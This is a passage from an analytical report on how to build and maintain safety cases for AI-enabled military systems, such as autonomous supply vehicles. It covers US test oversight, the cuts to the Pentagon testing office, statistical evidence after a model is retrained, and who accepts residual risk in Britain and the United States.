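The evaluation explicitly covers system safety, and the test strategy must explain how testers will assess safety in the functions that depend on AI. To prepare for service, the test organisations must also make it possible to detect changes in the data promptly, and support ways to disengage the system or return to an earlier version. These requirements would give a British supplier much of what the safety case needs. But the manual sets no minimum number of trials and no pass mark, so a programme can comply by recording everything on the list for 200 encounters.

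The rules may soon change, because DOT&E promised in its 2025 report, published in March 2026, to re-examine and overhaul its policies, guidance and manuals to support faster acquisition. It wants testers to combine data from contractors' trials, developmental tests and early use. This could help a safety case, because more encounters would count as evidence. It could also let a contractor's arranged demonstrations pass as realistic trials, so the records should show who ran each test and under what conditions.

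DOT&E's general remarks on AI in that report are mostly about missing resources. The office asks for investment in simulated ranges where testers can connect real hardware and software to realistic scenes. It also asks for experts in software integration and data analysis, whom it considers necessary to "quantify performance and risk of AI-enabled systems".

### Weapons that choose targets

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, adds requirements for armed systems. It does not apply to an unarmed supply vehicle, but would if the army mounted a gun on one and let the software aim it. The 2023 edition requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It also requires realistic developmental and operational tests against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures.

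Under the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, senior officials must approve most weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input, once before formal development and again before fielding. The exemptions include some human-supervised defences against sudden or overwhelming attacks, such as those that protect ships and bases. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. After a software change, testers must repeat enough tests to check that the safety features still work. The September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems has a section on the directive, and the operational test manual requires plans to satisfy it where it applies.

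The senior review resembles the British decision by an accountable person, because named officials must look at the evidence and approve the weapon. But the directive does not require a structured argument, so the reviewers could receive thousands of pages of test results without any explanation of why those results show that the weapon will not strike a civilian lorry.

### A much smaller testing office

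On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the previous total at 94. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gave a higher count, with 106 of 126 civilian posts filled. The order also ended contract support for the office, whose budget fell by almost 80 per cent.

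Hegseth wrote in his memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he estimated that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Unnamed sources cited in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) believed that the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a proposed missile defence system, had also partly triggered the cut.

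Former officials were divided on how much the cut would matter. Those who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine for *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* thought it could speed up fielding but might remove critical independent oversight. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reported that the office's second opinions might get worse, though safety might not suffer. The view that safety might not suffer is reasonable for familiar equipment, because the services still run their own tests. It is less convincing for learned components, because a service's testers may have little experience with them and an outside specialist is more likely to ask whether the test images came from the same drives as the training images.

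The best evidence on the effects comes from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. It breaks down most of the civilian posts by subject. Land warfare, which would presumably cover a supply vehicle, fell from 19 posts to 4 and had 5 by January 2026. Posts across all the listed subjects fell from 89 to 30, then rose to 45. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left it because they had ended or merged, and others because the testing office decided they no longer needed oversight.

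Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the contractor managing it had to stop work. These views come from people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and GAO did not identify any weapon that reached troops with a fault the old office would have caught. But the loss of expertise and data access is well documented.

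Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, have led the objections in Congress. In their first joint letter, they complained that the Pentagon had supplied no analysis to justify the cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Their second letter cites GAO's finding that only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route, were on the oversight list (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). GAO also reported staff concerns that the services might use this route to avoid some tests. A fast purchase of supply vehicles could therefore receive no DOT&E oversight.

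Congress has since required the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. It also asked for a report on the effects of the reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) noted that the office had not delivered the report by May 2026. In June the office was still analysing its workforce and workload.

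In August 2026, Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that DOT&E had removed all its public reports from its website. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story, says that the director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal of 25 years of unclassified reports because other countries could use AI to find American weaknesses in them. The watchdog group POGO found that the files were still on the site on 17 August, although the links had been removed, and published its own copies. The concern about AI is plausible, since a model can search and combine thousands of pages in minutes, but it comes late for reports that anyone could have downloaded for years. The law also still requires an unclassified version of each annual report.

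### Turning trial results into evidence

A British supplier should treat an American verdict such as "suitable" as background and use the records behind it. Those records could support several claims in the supply vehicles' safety case if the testers collect the right details.

| Claim in the safety case | What a trial by soldiers adds | What the testers must record |
|---|---|---|
| The detector triggers a stop in time | Encounters with people who behave as troops do | Every encounter, with the speed, light, weather and distance at the stop signal |
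| Each vehicle meets about one person an hour | A count from realistic routes | Everyone who comes near the track, seen by a sensor other than the detector |
| The lidar stop stays switched on | Evidence of whether unnecessary stops annoy soldiers into disabling it | Every stop, its cause, and every change of setting |
| A supervisor restarts halted vehicles safely | Decisions by people who are tired and busy | What the supervisor could see, what they decided and how long it took |
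| The results apply to the delivered vehicle | Nothing by itself | The exact version of the model, software, settings and sensors |

Operational testing is especially good at checking the second claim. If the vehicles in the trial meet three people an hour because soldiers use the track as a footpath, the detector's permitted miss rate is too high. Further work on stored images would not have revealed this.

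Testers need a rule for recording safety drivers' interventions, because these prevent the collisions that would otherwise reveal a detector's misses. Suppose a vehicle needs 23 metres to stop and the detector has sent no signal when a person is 20 metres ahead. If the safety driver brakes, the testers should record a miss even if nobody gets hurt. Counting only collisions would leave it out. Two such misses in a trial of 1,600 encounters would be strong evidence that the detector does not meet the limit, since a detector exactly at the limit would produce two or more in only about one trial in 87. Even a two-week trial can therefore expose a bad detector, although it is far too short to confirm that a detector meets the limit.

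None of this works if the supplier or the auditor cannot see the records. The testers keep the independent images from the developers, but the auditor has to see them to check that they resemble the tracks. Results may also need to stay secret from the enemy, who could exploit the fact that the detector overlooks people under ponchos. A security-cleared auditor can still examine such results, and the command summary can list the conditions in which use is forbidden without giving the reason. Secrecy does prevent criticism from outsiders, who might have thought of a defeater that the project team missed.

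Commercial ownership can be harder to overcome than military secrecy. The operational test manual tells American test organisations to help shape contracts so that they can obtain the training data, the trained model, the training methods and the safety documents. Data can be hard to get even for ordinary aircraft. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes how US Air Force officials struggled to get data on the T-7A trainer in time, and to transfer large files under cyber security rules. The article draws on a GAO audit that made 13 recommendations for updating test policy, seven of which the Pentagon fully accepted.

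If a vendor reports 5,000 encounters without a miss but refuses to release the logs, the auditor cannot tell how many different people the vehicles met or how often a safety driver braked first. The accountable person should give the figure little weight, however large it is. A buyer can avoid this problem by making the logs part of the delivery and having the test organisation keep its own copy from the first day of the trial. Both are much easier to obtain before the buyer signs the contract.

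## Keeping the safety case valid when the model is retrained

Suppose the supply vehicles run release 8 of the detector, and trials show that it misses people kneeling under ponchos. The supplier adds 4,000 images of such people and trains release 9. Retraining can change every value in the network, so release 9 may be better at detecting people under ponchos but worse at detecting people carrying stretchers, even though the supplier did not change the stretcher images. This may not show in the overall score. If release 8 missed 10 people in a test of 1,000 and release 9 misses 10 different people, both detect 99 per cent, but vehicles running release 9 would hit 10 people they would have stopped for with release 8.

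MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, warns in *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) that after a model update, earlier real or simulated miles "may no longer indicate safety quality". *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* adds that even a fleet that has already proved safer than human drivers could lose that advantage through one bad software update.

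### What ordinary change control can do

Engineers have long managed software changes with three tools, and each does part of the job for a learned component.

Configuration control means knowing exactly what went into each version. For the detector, that includes the network's parameters, the images and labels, the training program and its settings, the conversion for the onboard computer and the braking threshold. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024), UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, also requires makers to link monitoring data to the version that produced them. If half the fleet runs release 8 and half runs release 9, a near miss is of little use as evidence until someone knows which release the vehicle was running.

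In change impact analysis, engineers trace a change to every requirement, test and claim that it could affect. In ordinary code, they can often show that most of the program does not depend on an edited routine, so the evidence for those parts remains valid. They cannot isolate a change this way inside a neural network, so they have to assume that retraining affects every claim about what the detector recognises. Outside the network, they can still use the analysis to show that the brakes are unaffected and to catch side effects, such as a larger network that takes 0.2 seconds longer to respond and so adds 1.7 metres to the stopping distance at 30 km/h.

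Regression testing repeats old tests to find out what a change has broken. It is cheap for a detector because the vehicles can record their encounters and testers can replay the recordings to a new release overnight. After about 187 days the fleet would have nearly 30,000 recordings, roughly the number needed to test each later release against the full limit of one miss in 10,000. There are some catches:

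- Once release 8 brakes, the recording shows a vehicle slowing down. If release 9 has not signalled by then, nobody can tell whether it would have signalled in time, so the testers have to stage that encounter again.
- Someone must find the people whom release 8 missed, using a sensor other than the detector.
- Developers will want to train on the recordings, which are the best images they have. Any that they use can no longer serve as independent tests.
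- Passing becomes easier with repeated attempts. If ten candidate networks are all exactly at the limit and their results are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes.

The supplier should therefore choose a candidate using its own data and let the verifiers test only that one. The recordings also go out of date, so a set from last summer is weak evidence of how the model will perform this winter.

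### A contract around the model

A modular safety case divides the argument into parts that rely on one another only through stated promises, often called contracts. The detector's contract might apply only with a clean camera, enough light and a speed of at most 30 km/h. Under those conditions, the detector would have to signal in time for all but a stated share of people, within a stated response time and with few unnecessary stops. The arguments about brakes and routes would depend on the detector only through this contract, so after retraining the supplier would have to renew only the detector's part of the case.

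This limits where work is needed but does not necessarily reduce the amount. If the contract requires fewer than one miss in 10,000, renewing it still takes about 30,000 encounters. If the vehicle has a lidar stop and the detector only has to miss fewer than one person in 100, then 299 encounters without a miss are enough, which takes about ten vehicle hours at two minutes each. A contract therefore helps most when other equipment allows a less strict limit on misses.

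The contract also needs a separate limit on how often the detector misses people whom the lidar also misses. Suppose release 9 still misses 1 person in 100, but the proportion of its misses that share a cause with the lidar's rises from 1 to 10 per cent. By the earlier calculation for two sensors, both would then miss about 1 person in 900 instead of 1 in 5,000. Release 9 would still satisfy a contract that lacked this limit, but the fleet would hit more than five times as many people.

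### Claims tied to live data

Tests before release cannot cover everything that changes afterwards. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, questions whether a definition of safety tied to a given environment, as in Def Stan 00-056, still works when the environment is changing and nobody can fully define it. One response is a dynamic safety case, which links claims to data from the systems in use so that engineers can see when the evidence for a claim is weakening.

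UL 4600 does this with safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each attached to a particular claim. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false and someone has to act. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators are meant to warn before anyone gets hurt. UL 4600 does not allow makers to rely on lagging indicators alone.

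A good leading indicator for the supply vehicles would be the number of times the lidar stops a vehicle for a person whom the detector has not reported. Each such stop is a detector miss that hurt nobody. With 160 encounters a day and a miss rate of 1 in 100, the fleet should have about 11 a week. If the supplier sets the alarm threshold at 18 a week, it will get a false alarm in about 4 weeks out of 100. If the miss rate doubles, the alarm has an 85 per cent chance of going off in the first week. Detecting the same change from collisions could take months. However, somebody has to watch the film of every lidar stop to check whether the vehicle stopped for a person or a bush.

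This indicator would not register people whom both sensors miss. Ratiu and colleagues point out that, more generally, a claim can be false while its indicator shows no problem. They add that engineers can attach indicators to only some of the claims in a large safety case, and that a warning may come too late to prevent an accident. They propose a second layer of indicators to check the first. For example, a collision that no first-layer indicator predicted would show that the first layer is inadequate. They have not yet tested this on a fleet.

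A threshold also discards information, because 17 stops and 3 stops both pass. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes adjusting the confidence in each claim as data arrive, using a logic that separates disbelief from lack of knowledge. A month with few stops could then add some support to a claim. But engineers must still decide what to measure, and Gohar and colleagues note that continuous methods generally need triggers specified in advance. Their defeater cards record the software version in which each doubt arose and what should cause the team to reopen that doubt. For release 9, the team would most obviously reopen the card on ponchos.

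Aviation has used safety performance indicators for years, but there is little public evidence about how well they protect road vehicles that rely on machine learning. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how BMW monitors customers' cars with its Personal Pilot L3, which drives without constant human supervision in some conditions. For example, a team works around the clock to analyse every manoeuvre in which a car puts itself into a safe state. The paper reports that the system is operating "within the expected norms". This is a manufacturer's assessment of its own product, and we can't tell from a fleet without serious problems whether the monitoring would have caught one.

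### Changes agreed in advance

Medical regulators have another way to handle frequent updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many new devices by comparing them with a device already on the market. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives this process as an example of a "no worse than before" argument. For devices that use AI, the FDA also accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, what results would be acceptable, and how the changes could affect risk. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, updates that stay within it need no new submission.

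A plan for the detector could allow retraining on new images as long as the network design, camera and tracks stay the same. It would exclude a new camera, a higher speed or a move to another theatre. This would largely settle in advance whether a monthly update is a significant change to the design.

The plan should set acceptance limits against the original safety requirement, never against the previous release. If each release may miss up to 5 per cent more people than the one before, the miss rate could be 80 per cent higher after twelve releases, even though every update passed. The plan also needs a rule for when to stop retrying, since a supplier whose release fails will be tempted to keep retraining until one passes.

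### The X-62A

The US Air Force has changed flight software quickly on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. In 2023 it flew dogfights under AI control against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights in the first half of December 2022, but two programmes shared those flights, so the two totals cannot be added.

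The safety of these flights depended on equipment that the team did not keep changing. According to the trade publication The Air Current, a system of "safety trips" dating from the late 1990s monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Calspan's *X-62A completes first successful VSS flight* adds that the original flight control computer stays in place alongside the test system. The safety pilot can also disconnect the AI at any time. Kohler reports that nobody had to do this during the dogfights, but he does not say how often the automatic trips operated.

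The school's chief test pilot rated every flight test "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. An official on one of the programmes said the safety trips let the team fly an agent, update it and fly the new version within hours. The tests were still necessary. A programme manager told Breaking Defense in December 2022 that there had been "some differences" from the simulations, though no major problems.

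These flights are good evidence that unchanging protection makes rapid testing possible, but they are almost no evidence about the AI's own safety. By the zero-failure rule, 21 flights without an accident show only that the accident rate is probably below about 1 in 7 flights, and the software kept changing between flights. The aircraft also had a trained pilot aboard and room to recover, which an uncrewed aircraft in combat may lack.

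Changes to the equipment around the AI take longer. In April 2026 the school added another company's agent and tested new rules to keep agents within limits set by the user. In a parallel campaign, an agent used a live infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts over eight flights (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*). Ground testing for both campaigns took up to three months (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). The supplier of the supply vehicles should expect a similar difference in time between retraining the detector and replacing its camera.

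### Language models as authors and reviewers

Updating the documents can also be slow, since some safety cases run to hundreds of pages. Chen and colleagues feed spreadsheets into software that draws the argument. Lee and colleagues propose one program to revise the safety case after every round of design or testing, another to check it for an outside body, and a registry to keep each approved version.

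Language models could do some of this work. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them as reviewers: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models reviewed three safety cases and one security case, all written by people, against four criteria, such as whether the argument was easy to follow and whether it could withstand criticism. The researchers used three kinds of instructions and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews. An assessor scored each review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

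| Model | Average score with brief instructions | Average score with steps and an example |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.53 |

The averages obscure a weak result for DeepSeek-R1. When it was given steps and an example to help it look for ways to defeat an argument, it scored 1.1 for being informative but a worse 3 for being useful. The models' ratings of which cases were good also agreed less than chance would predict in 9 of 12 comparisons.

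The language models' errors included citing parts of the argument that did not exist, overlooking claims that had no evidence, and complaining about documents they had not been given. In a safety case for an infusion pump, two claims had the same label, but only one lacked evidence. Gemini wrongly reported that both did. DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified the unsupported claim and suggested test results that could fill the gap.

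Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary. Current models are much stronger than the ones they tested, so these scores probably understate what a model can do. Stronger models would not remove the limits of the experiment's design. One of the researchers scored all the reviews, there was no list of known faults to check them against, and nobody measured whether the reviews saved time. The experiment also didn't have models write safety cases. A model that reviews a safety case it wrote may miss the same gap both times.

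For a learned component, writing is seldom the slowest step. If a team needs 14 days to revise the documents and 187 days to gather the encounters, a model that did all the writing instantly would shorten the work by 7 per cent. It would help more with a routine update that needs only days of testing, for example by finding every claim that still cites results from release 8.

### Release 9, claim by claim

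Suppose the vehicles have the lidar stop, and the detector's contract allows it to miss fewer than 1 person in 100. The change impact analysis for release 9 might look like this:

| Claim | After retraining | What the supplier does |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle can stop within 25 metres | Stands | Nothing |
| The lidar registers anyone in the path by 25 metres | Stands | Nothing |
| The stop signal reaches the brakes whatever the detector does | Stands if the update changed nothing outside the detector | Repeats a short test with deliberate faults |
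| Each vehicle meets about one person an hour | Stands | Compares it with last month's count |
| The images cover every listed condition | Needs review | Checks the new images and their labels |
| The detector responds fast enough | Lapses | Times it on the vehicle's own computer |
| The detector misses fewer than 1 person in 100 | Lapses | Replays the recordings and stages 299 new encounters |
| The detector and the lidar seldom miss the same person | Lapses | Tests people lying down, in long grass, and in fog and dust |
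| Unnecessary stops are rare | Lapses | Replays film of empty track |

Most of this could fit into a week. The fog tests are the exception because they have to wait for fog, so the supplier may have to forbid the use of release 9 in fog until they are complete.

The army could then put release 9 on two vehicles for five days before the other eighteen. Those two would meet about 80 people, which is too few to confirm the contract but enough to expose a gross fault. A detector that misses 1 person in 20 would have a 98 per cent chance of missing at least one of them, and the lidar should stop the vehicle when that happens. Salako and Muhammad describe a statistical version of this approach, in which each stage of deployment depends on a cautious forecast based on the safe operation so far.

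### Letting the old hours count

The 4,800 hours that the fleet drove with release 8 still support the claims about brakes, lidar and routes. Whether they are evidence about release 9's miss rate depends on how the two releases are related.

Being fairly sure that the new release is no worse is not enough. Littlewood and colleagues show that if the old miss rate is p, and an assessor has confidence c that the new one is no higher, the worst expected miss rate is:

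1 − c × (1 − p)

With p at 1 in 10,000 and c at 99 per cent, the result is about 1 in 99. The 1 per cent of doubt contributes far more to this figure than the record does, because the formula allows for a new release that misses everybody. A short test would rule out a release that bad, but smaller losses of performance would take longer to rule out.

More evidence that the old version is safe can reduce confidence in the new one. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) gives an example in which this happens after about 500 million faultless trials. If the old version turns out to be nearly perfect, the new one can hardly be better, so the assessor has more reason to suspect that the change made the system worse.

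The paradox disappears if the assessor can argue that the new version is no worse however good or bad the old one was. Let φ be the confidence in that argument, g the engineering goal and r the required limit. As the old record grows without limit, the cautious confidence after n new encounters without a miss approaches:

φ(1 − g)ⁿ ÷ (φ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − r)ⁿ)

This formula has the same form as the earlier one for a system with no predecessor, except that φ replaces the prior confidence that the system meets its goal. For a goal of 1 miss in 100,000 and a limit of 1 in 10,000, an assessor with 90 per cent confidence in the improvement would still need about 8,300 new encounters. With 95 per cent confidence or more, the assessor would need no new encounters if the existing record were long enough. A record of 4,800 hours is too short to justify as much credit.

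Retraining alone rarely justifies such confidence, because release 9 may miss people whom release 8 would have caught. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe a change that does justify it, in which engineers add an independent monitor that can trigger the safety action. The supplier could do the same by keeping release 8 on the vehicle and letting either release trigger a stop. If running both slows neither of them, the pair can miss only people whom release 8 would have missed. Release 8's record is then evidence about the pair's miss rate, but not about its rate of unnecessary stops. If each release causes 16 unnecessary stops a day across the fleet, at different moments, the pair will cause 32, and the extra stops are dangerous within range of enemy mortars.

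Old evidence can also count in part. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving with its software unchanged. In its example, 1,000 old scenarios without a failure replace about 120 new ones, and further old scenarios add less and less. The paper leaves software updates to future work, so a supplier can't yet apply that ratio to a retrained detector.

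The supplier won't want to keep running every old release forever. While both are running, the vehicles can log each person whom release 8 reports in time and release 9 does not. If release 9 signals in time for about 30,000 people in a row, that is enough evidence to support the full claim for release 9 alone, and the supplier can remove release 8. At 160 encounters a day, this takes 187 days, and a supplier on a monthly schedule would produce six more releases in that time.

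## Fielding fast, and who accepts the missing evidence

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, whose recommendations the British government accepted, set targets of two years for signing contracts on major platforms, one year for upgrades to modular equipment, and three months for commercial products that the forces can adopt quickly. The three-month target is about half the 187 days of normal running that the supply vehicles need to encounter 30,000 people. The review also called for at least 10 per cent of the equipment budget to go to novel technology.

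All three targets end when the contract is signed, so they don't change how long a test takes, but they leave less time to negotiate one. A buyer with a three-month target has to settle both the price and the terms for evidence in that time.

### The deadlines on each side of the Atlantic

Defence Reform, the reorganisation of the British Ministry of Defence, has put buyers and users under different leaders. The *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026), published by the ministry, divides the department into four Areas, two of which are the National Armaments Director's group and the armed forces. Each Area's leader answers for the safety risks of its own activities. An official trying to meet a contract deadline may therefore report to a different leader from the commander who will run the vehicles.

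A British project must meet the same safety standard however fast it moves. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy (JSP 376)* (2024) requires everything a programme delivers for use, including interim versions, to comply in full with the safety requirements and have a safety case. If the design is too immature for that, the programme needs exemptions, waivers or concessions before anyone uses the product. A team that only wants to experiment with a prototype must first assess the risks, and must also work out how the product could later meet the safety requirements. The policy covers all this in a few paragraphs, and the contents page of the April 2024 edition marked the chapter on non-standard acquisition "to follow".

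American military programmes can use several fast acquisition routes. The route for urgent needs aims to equip troops within two years. The middle tier of acquisition allows up to five years to field a working prototype, or six months to start producing a proven design. The software route requires a first usable release within a year of funding and new capabilities at least once a year after that. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this the preferred route for software. That November he began grouping programmes under portfolio acquisition executives, who have more freedom to trade cost and performance against speed.

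The limit for fielding the newest general-purpose AI models is 30 days from release. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, trace this rule to the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which also set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the one-month deadline. It named assurance as one of four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it didn't make any office responsible for assurance or direct money to it.

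The Pentagon's September 2026 instruction on software is more careful. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), developers must treat code written by AI as "unverified input", and a human must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. For systems that contain AI, the responsible organisation must check before deployment that performance benchmarks are good enough, and must keep monitoring them in use. It must also record the models, versions and significant data sets behind the software. A British supplier could include that record directly in the information set. But each organisation sets its own risk requirements, so two of them could accept very different miss rates for the same detector.

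A new organisation may soon add to the pressure. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. They plan to talk to Congress by the end of December 2026 about the command's powers to buy equipment. If no legislation follows, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo. Nobody has yet settled who in the command would accept safety risk, and Congress could usefully ask about that before it grants the buying powers.

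### What can overlap and what has to wait

A fast programme saves most of its time by doing things at once. For the supply vehicles, the steps might overlap like this:

| Step | What it can overlap with | What limits how short it can be |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on evidence and access to logs | The rest of the contract talks | It has to finish before signature |
| Find hazards and list conditions | Contract talks and early data collection | Access to soldiers who know the tracks |
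| Collect and label images | Tests of brakes and lidar | Weather and seasons |
| Test the brakes, the lidar and the stop signal | Training of the detector | A few days, once there is a vehicle |
| Test the detector | Writing up the other results, but not further training | The number of encounters |
| Audit | Every earlier step | The final results have to exist |
| Decide whether to field | Nothing | Reading time |

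The detector test is the hardest to speed up. A second test team doesn't help if the supplier changes the model halfway through, because the teams will have tested two different detectors, each only halfway. More vehicles or staged encounters help, but adding the lidar stop saves the most time, since the detector then needs only 299 encounters and a search for shared causes of failure. A team with a tight deadline should therefore consider design changes before turning to the paperwork.

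Testing across seasons is almost as hard to speed up. The supplier can fly a vehicle to Norway to find snow in September, but the tracks and people there will differ from those in the theatre. As with fog, it may be quicker to forbid use in snow until the weather allows a test.

The Ministry of Defence warns that running phases in parallel may add complexity, technical risk and safety risk. For example, if one team measures stopping distances while another is choosing heavier tyres, the measurements may no longer apply once the tyres change. Somebody has to track which results depend on decisions that are still open, and the schedule has to leave time to repeat those tests.

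The British government said in June 2025 that drone technology in Ukraine was evolving every six weeks on average. Six weeks is too short for the supply vehicles' test, but mass use produces evidence faster than a fleet of twenty can. If an army launched 500 drones of one version a day (an invented figure), it would launch 21,000 in six weeks. If none of those launches injured its own troops, the record would support a claim of fewer than one such injury in 7,000 launches, but only if every unit reported every injury, which is hard to do under fire. The record would also not show whether the next version's target recogniser was safe.

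### Fielding with a gap in the evidence

British rules allow several ways to field a system whose safety case is incomplete. These routes are legitimate as long as it stays clear what the safety case is missing.

One way to field equipment faster is to do less safety work where there is less danger. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026) lets a programme consider whether simple, low-risk equipment needs only a risk assessment, and whether trials and training need their own safety cases. The supplier of the supply vehicles could begin with a narrow safety case that covers only use on an empty range. It could also agree with the ministry to tailor Def Stan 00-056, for example by writing one safety case report where a larger project would write three. But a deadline doesn't make a truck less dangerous, so it is a poor reason to drop the search for counter-evidence.

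For the gaps that remain, clause 10.3.3 of Def Stan 00-056 provides for a stated rationale for operating despite shortfalls. The current safety rules similarly expect a programme that has not fully met its safety requirements to set out the residual risk and what it will do to reduce it further. For the supply vehicles, with invented details, the rationale might read:

- Missing evidence: the detector has missed nobody in 3,000 staged encounters, but the full claim needs about 30,000, and none of the trials took place in snow.
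- Reason to field now: enemy drones are killing about one truck driver a month on this route.
- Limits: no snow, no more than 15 km/h, and only tracks where a vehicle meets at most one person in ten hours.
- Closing the gap: the vehicles log every encounter, and the auditor reviews the logs each month.
- End date: permission lapses after 90 days, or at the first miss.

Limiting the fleet to tracks with a tenth of the people lets it meet its target of one collision per 10,000 hours with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, and 3,000 encounters without a miss are just enough to support that rate. Halving the speed cuts the stopping distance from 23 metres to about 7. Within these limits, the supplier has most of the evidence it needs, and the accountable person has much less to accept without evidence. However, deliveries are slower and the army can't use some routes.

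A staged release limits the harm from any remaining gap in the evidence. If the detector's true miss rate were 1 person in 1,000, twenty vehicles on the original tracks would hit someone about every six days, while two would do so about every two months. Two vehicles also gather evidence a tenth as fast, so the supplier should continue staged encounters elsewhere.

An exemption, by contrast, removes a legal obstacle without adding any evidence. The Ministry of Defence reserves exemptions from statutory standards for cases where officials have considered and rejected every other course, and its 2026 rules require each exemption to be approved for a defined period and reviewed before it expires. The expiry date is valuable because, without one, a concession granted in the first month of a war can easily become the army's normal practice by the third year.

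Small gaps in evidence can also add up. The Ministry of Defence wants the risk assessment to consider the cumulative effect of shortfalls in maintenance, training and crewing, and the same reasoning applies to evidence. One official might accept a detector that the supplier has tested only to 1 miss in 100, because the lidar backs it up. Another might let soldiers switch off the lidar on a dangerous track, because the detector is still running. Each decision looks reasonable alone, but together they would allow 1.6 collisions a day on tracks where the vehicles meet one person an hour.

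### Who signs

In Britain, the senior responsible owner, who is accountable for delivering the programme, must provide equipment that is safe to operate and tell the user what risk remains. The user, usually in one of the military commands, is then responsible for operating it safely and may also be a duty holder. American policy has long used a risk's level in the safety matrix to determine who accepts it.

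| Question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts risk before fielding? | The senior responsible owner | The programme manager for low and medium risks, the programme executive for serious ones, and the service's acquisition chief for high ones |
| What part does the user play? | Formally takes ownership and becomes accountable for safe operation | A representative must agree in writing to serious and high risks |
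| Who can relax the rules? | The Defence Safety Authority, for its own regulations | The Barrier Removal Board, for many AI requirements that are not in law |
| Where does a risk go if nobody can reduce it enough? | Up the chain of command, and in the end to the defence secretary | Up the acquisition chain |

Engineers rated the supply vehicles' risk as serious when they assessed one vehicle and as high when they assessed the fleet of twenty. Under the American arrangement, the choice between assessing one vehicle and assessing the fleet therefore also determines whether the service's acquisition chief sees the form.

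Both countries first require a signature from someone who is also responsible for cost and schedule. Britain then makes a second person, whose own troops will be walking on the tracks, personally accountable. This is the better design, but only if the second person can refuse. The Ministry of Defence makes a senior duty holder personally responsible for ensuring a safe system of work with the resources it needs. But its Defence Safety Committee, the senior forum for challenge on safety, does not decide how to fund risk reduction. A duty holder who needs £2 million for lidars has to request it through the chain of command while the vehicles are already waiting at the port.

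The ministry's central reviewers, the Acquisition Safety Cell, advise the committee that approves major investments on whether a programme is following the safety policy. They give no opinion on whether the product is safe, which is left to the people who sign.

### Can a duty holder judge a neural network?

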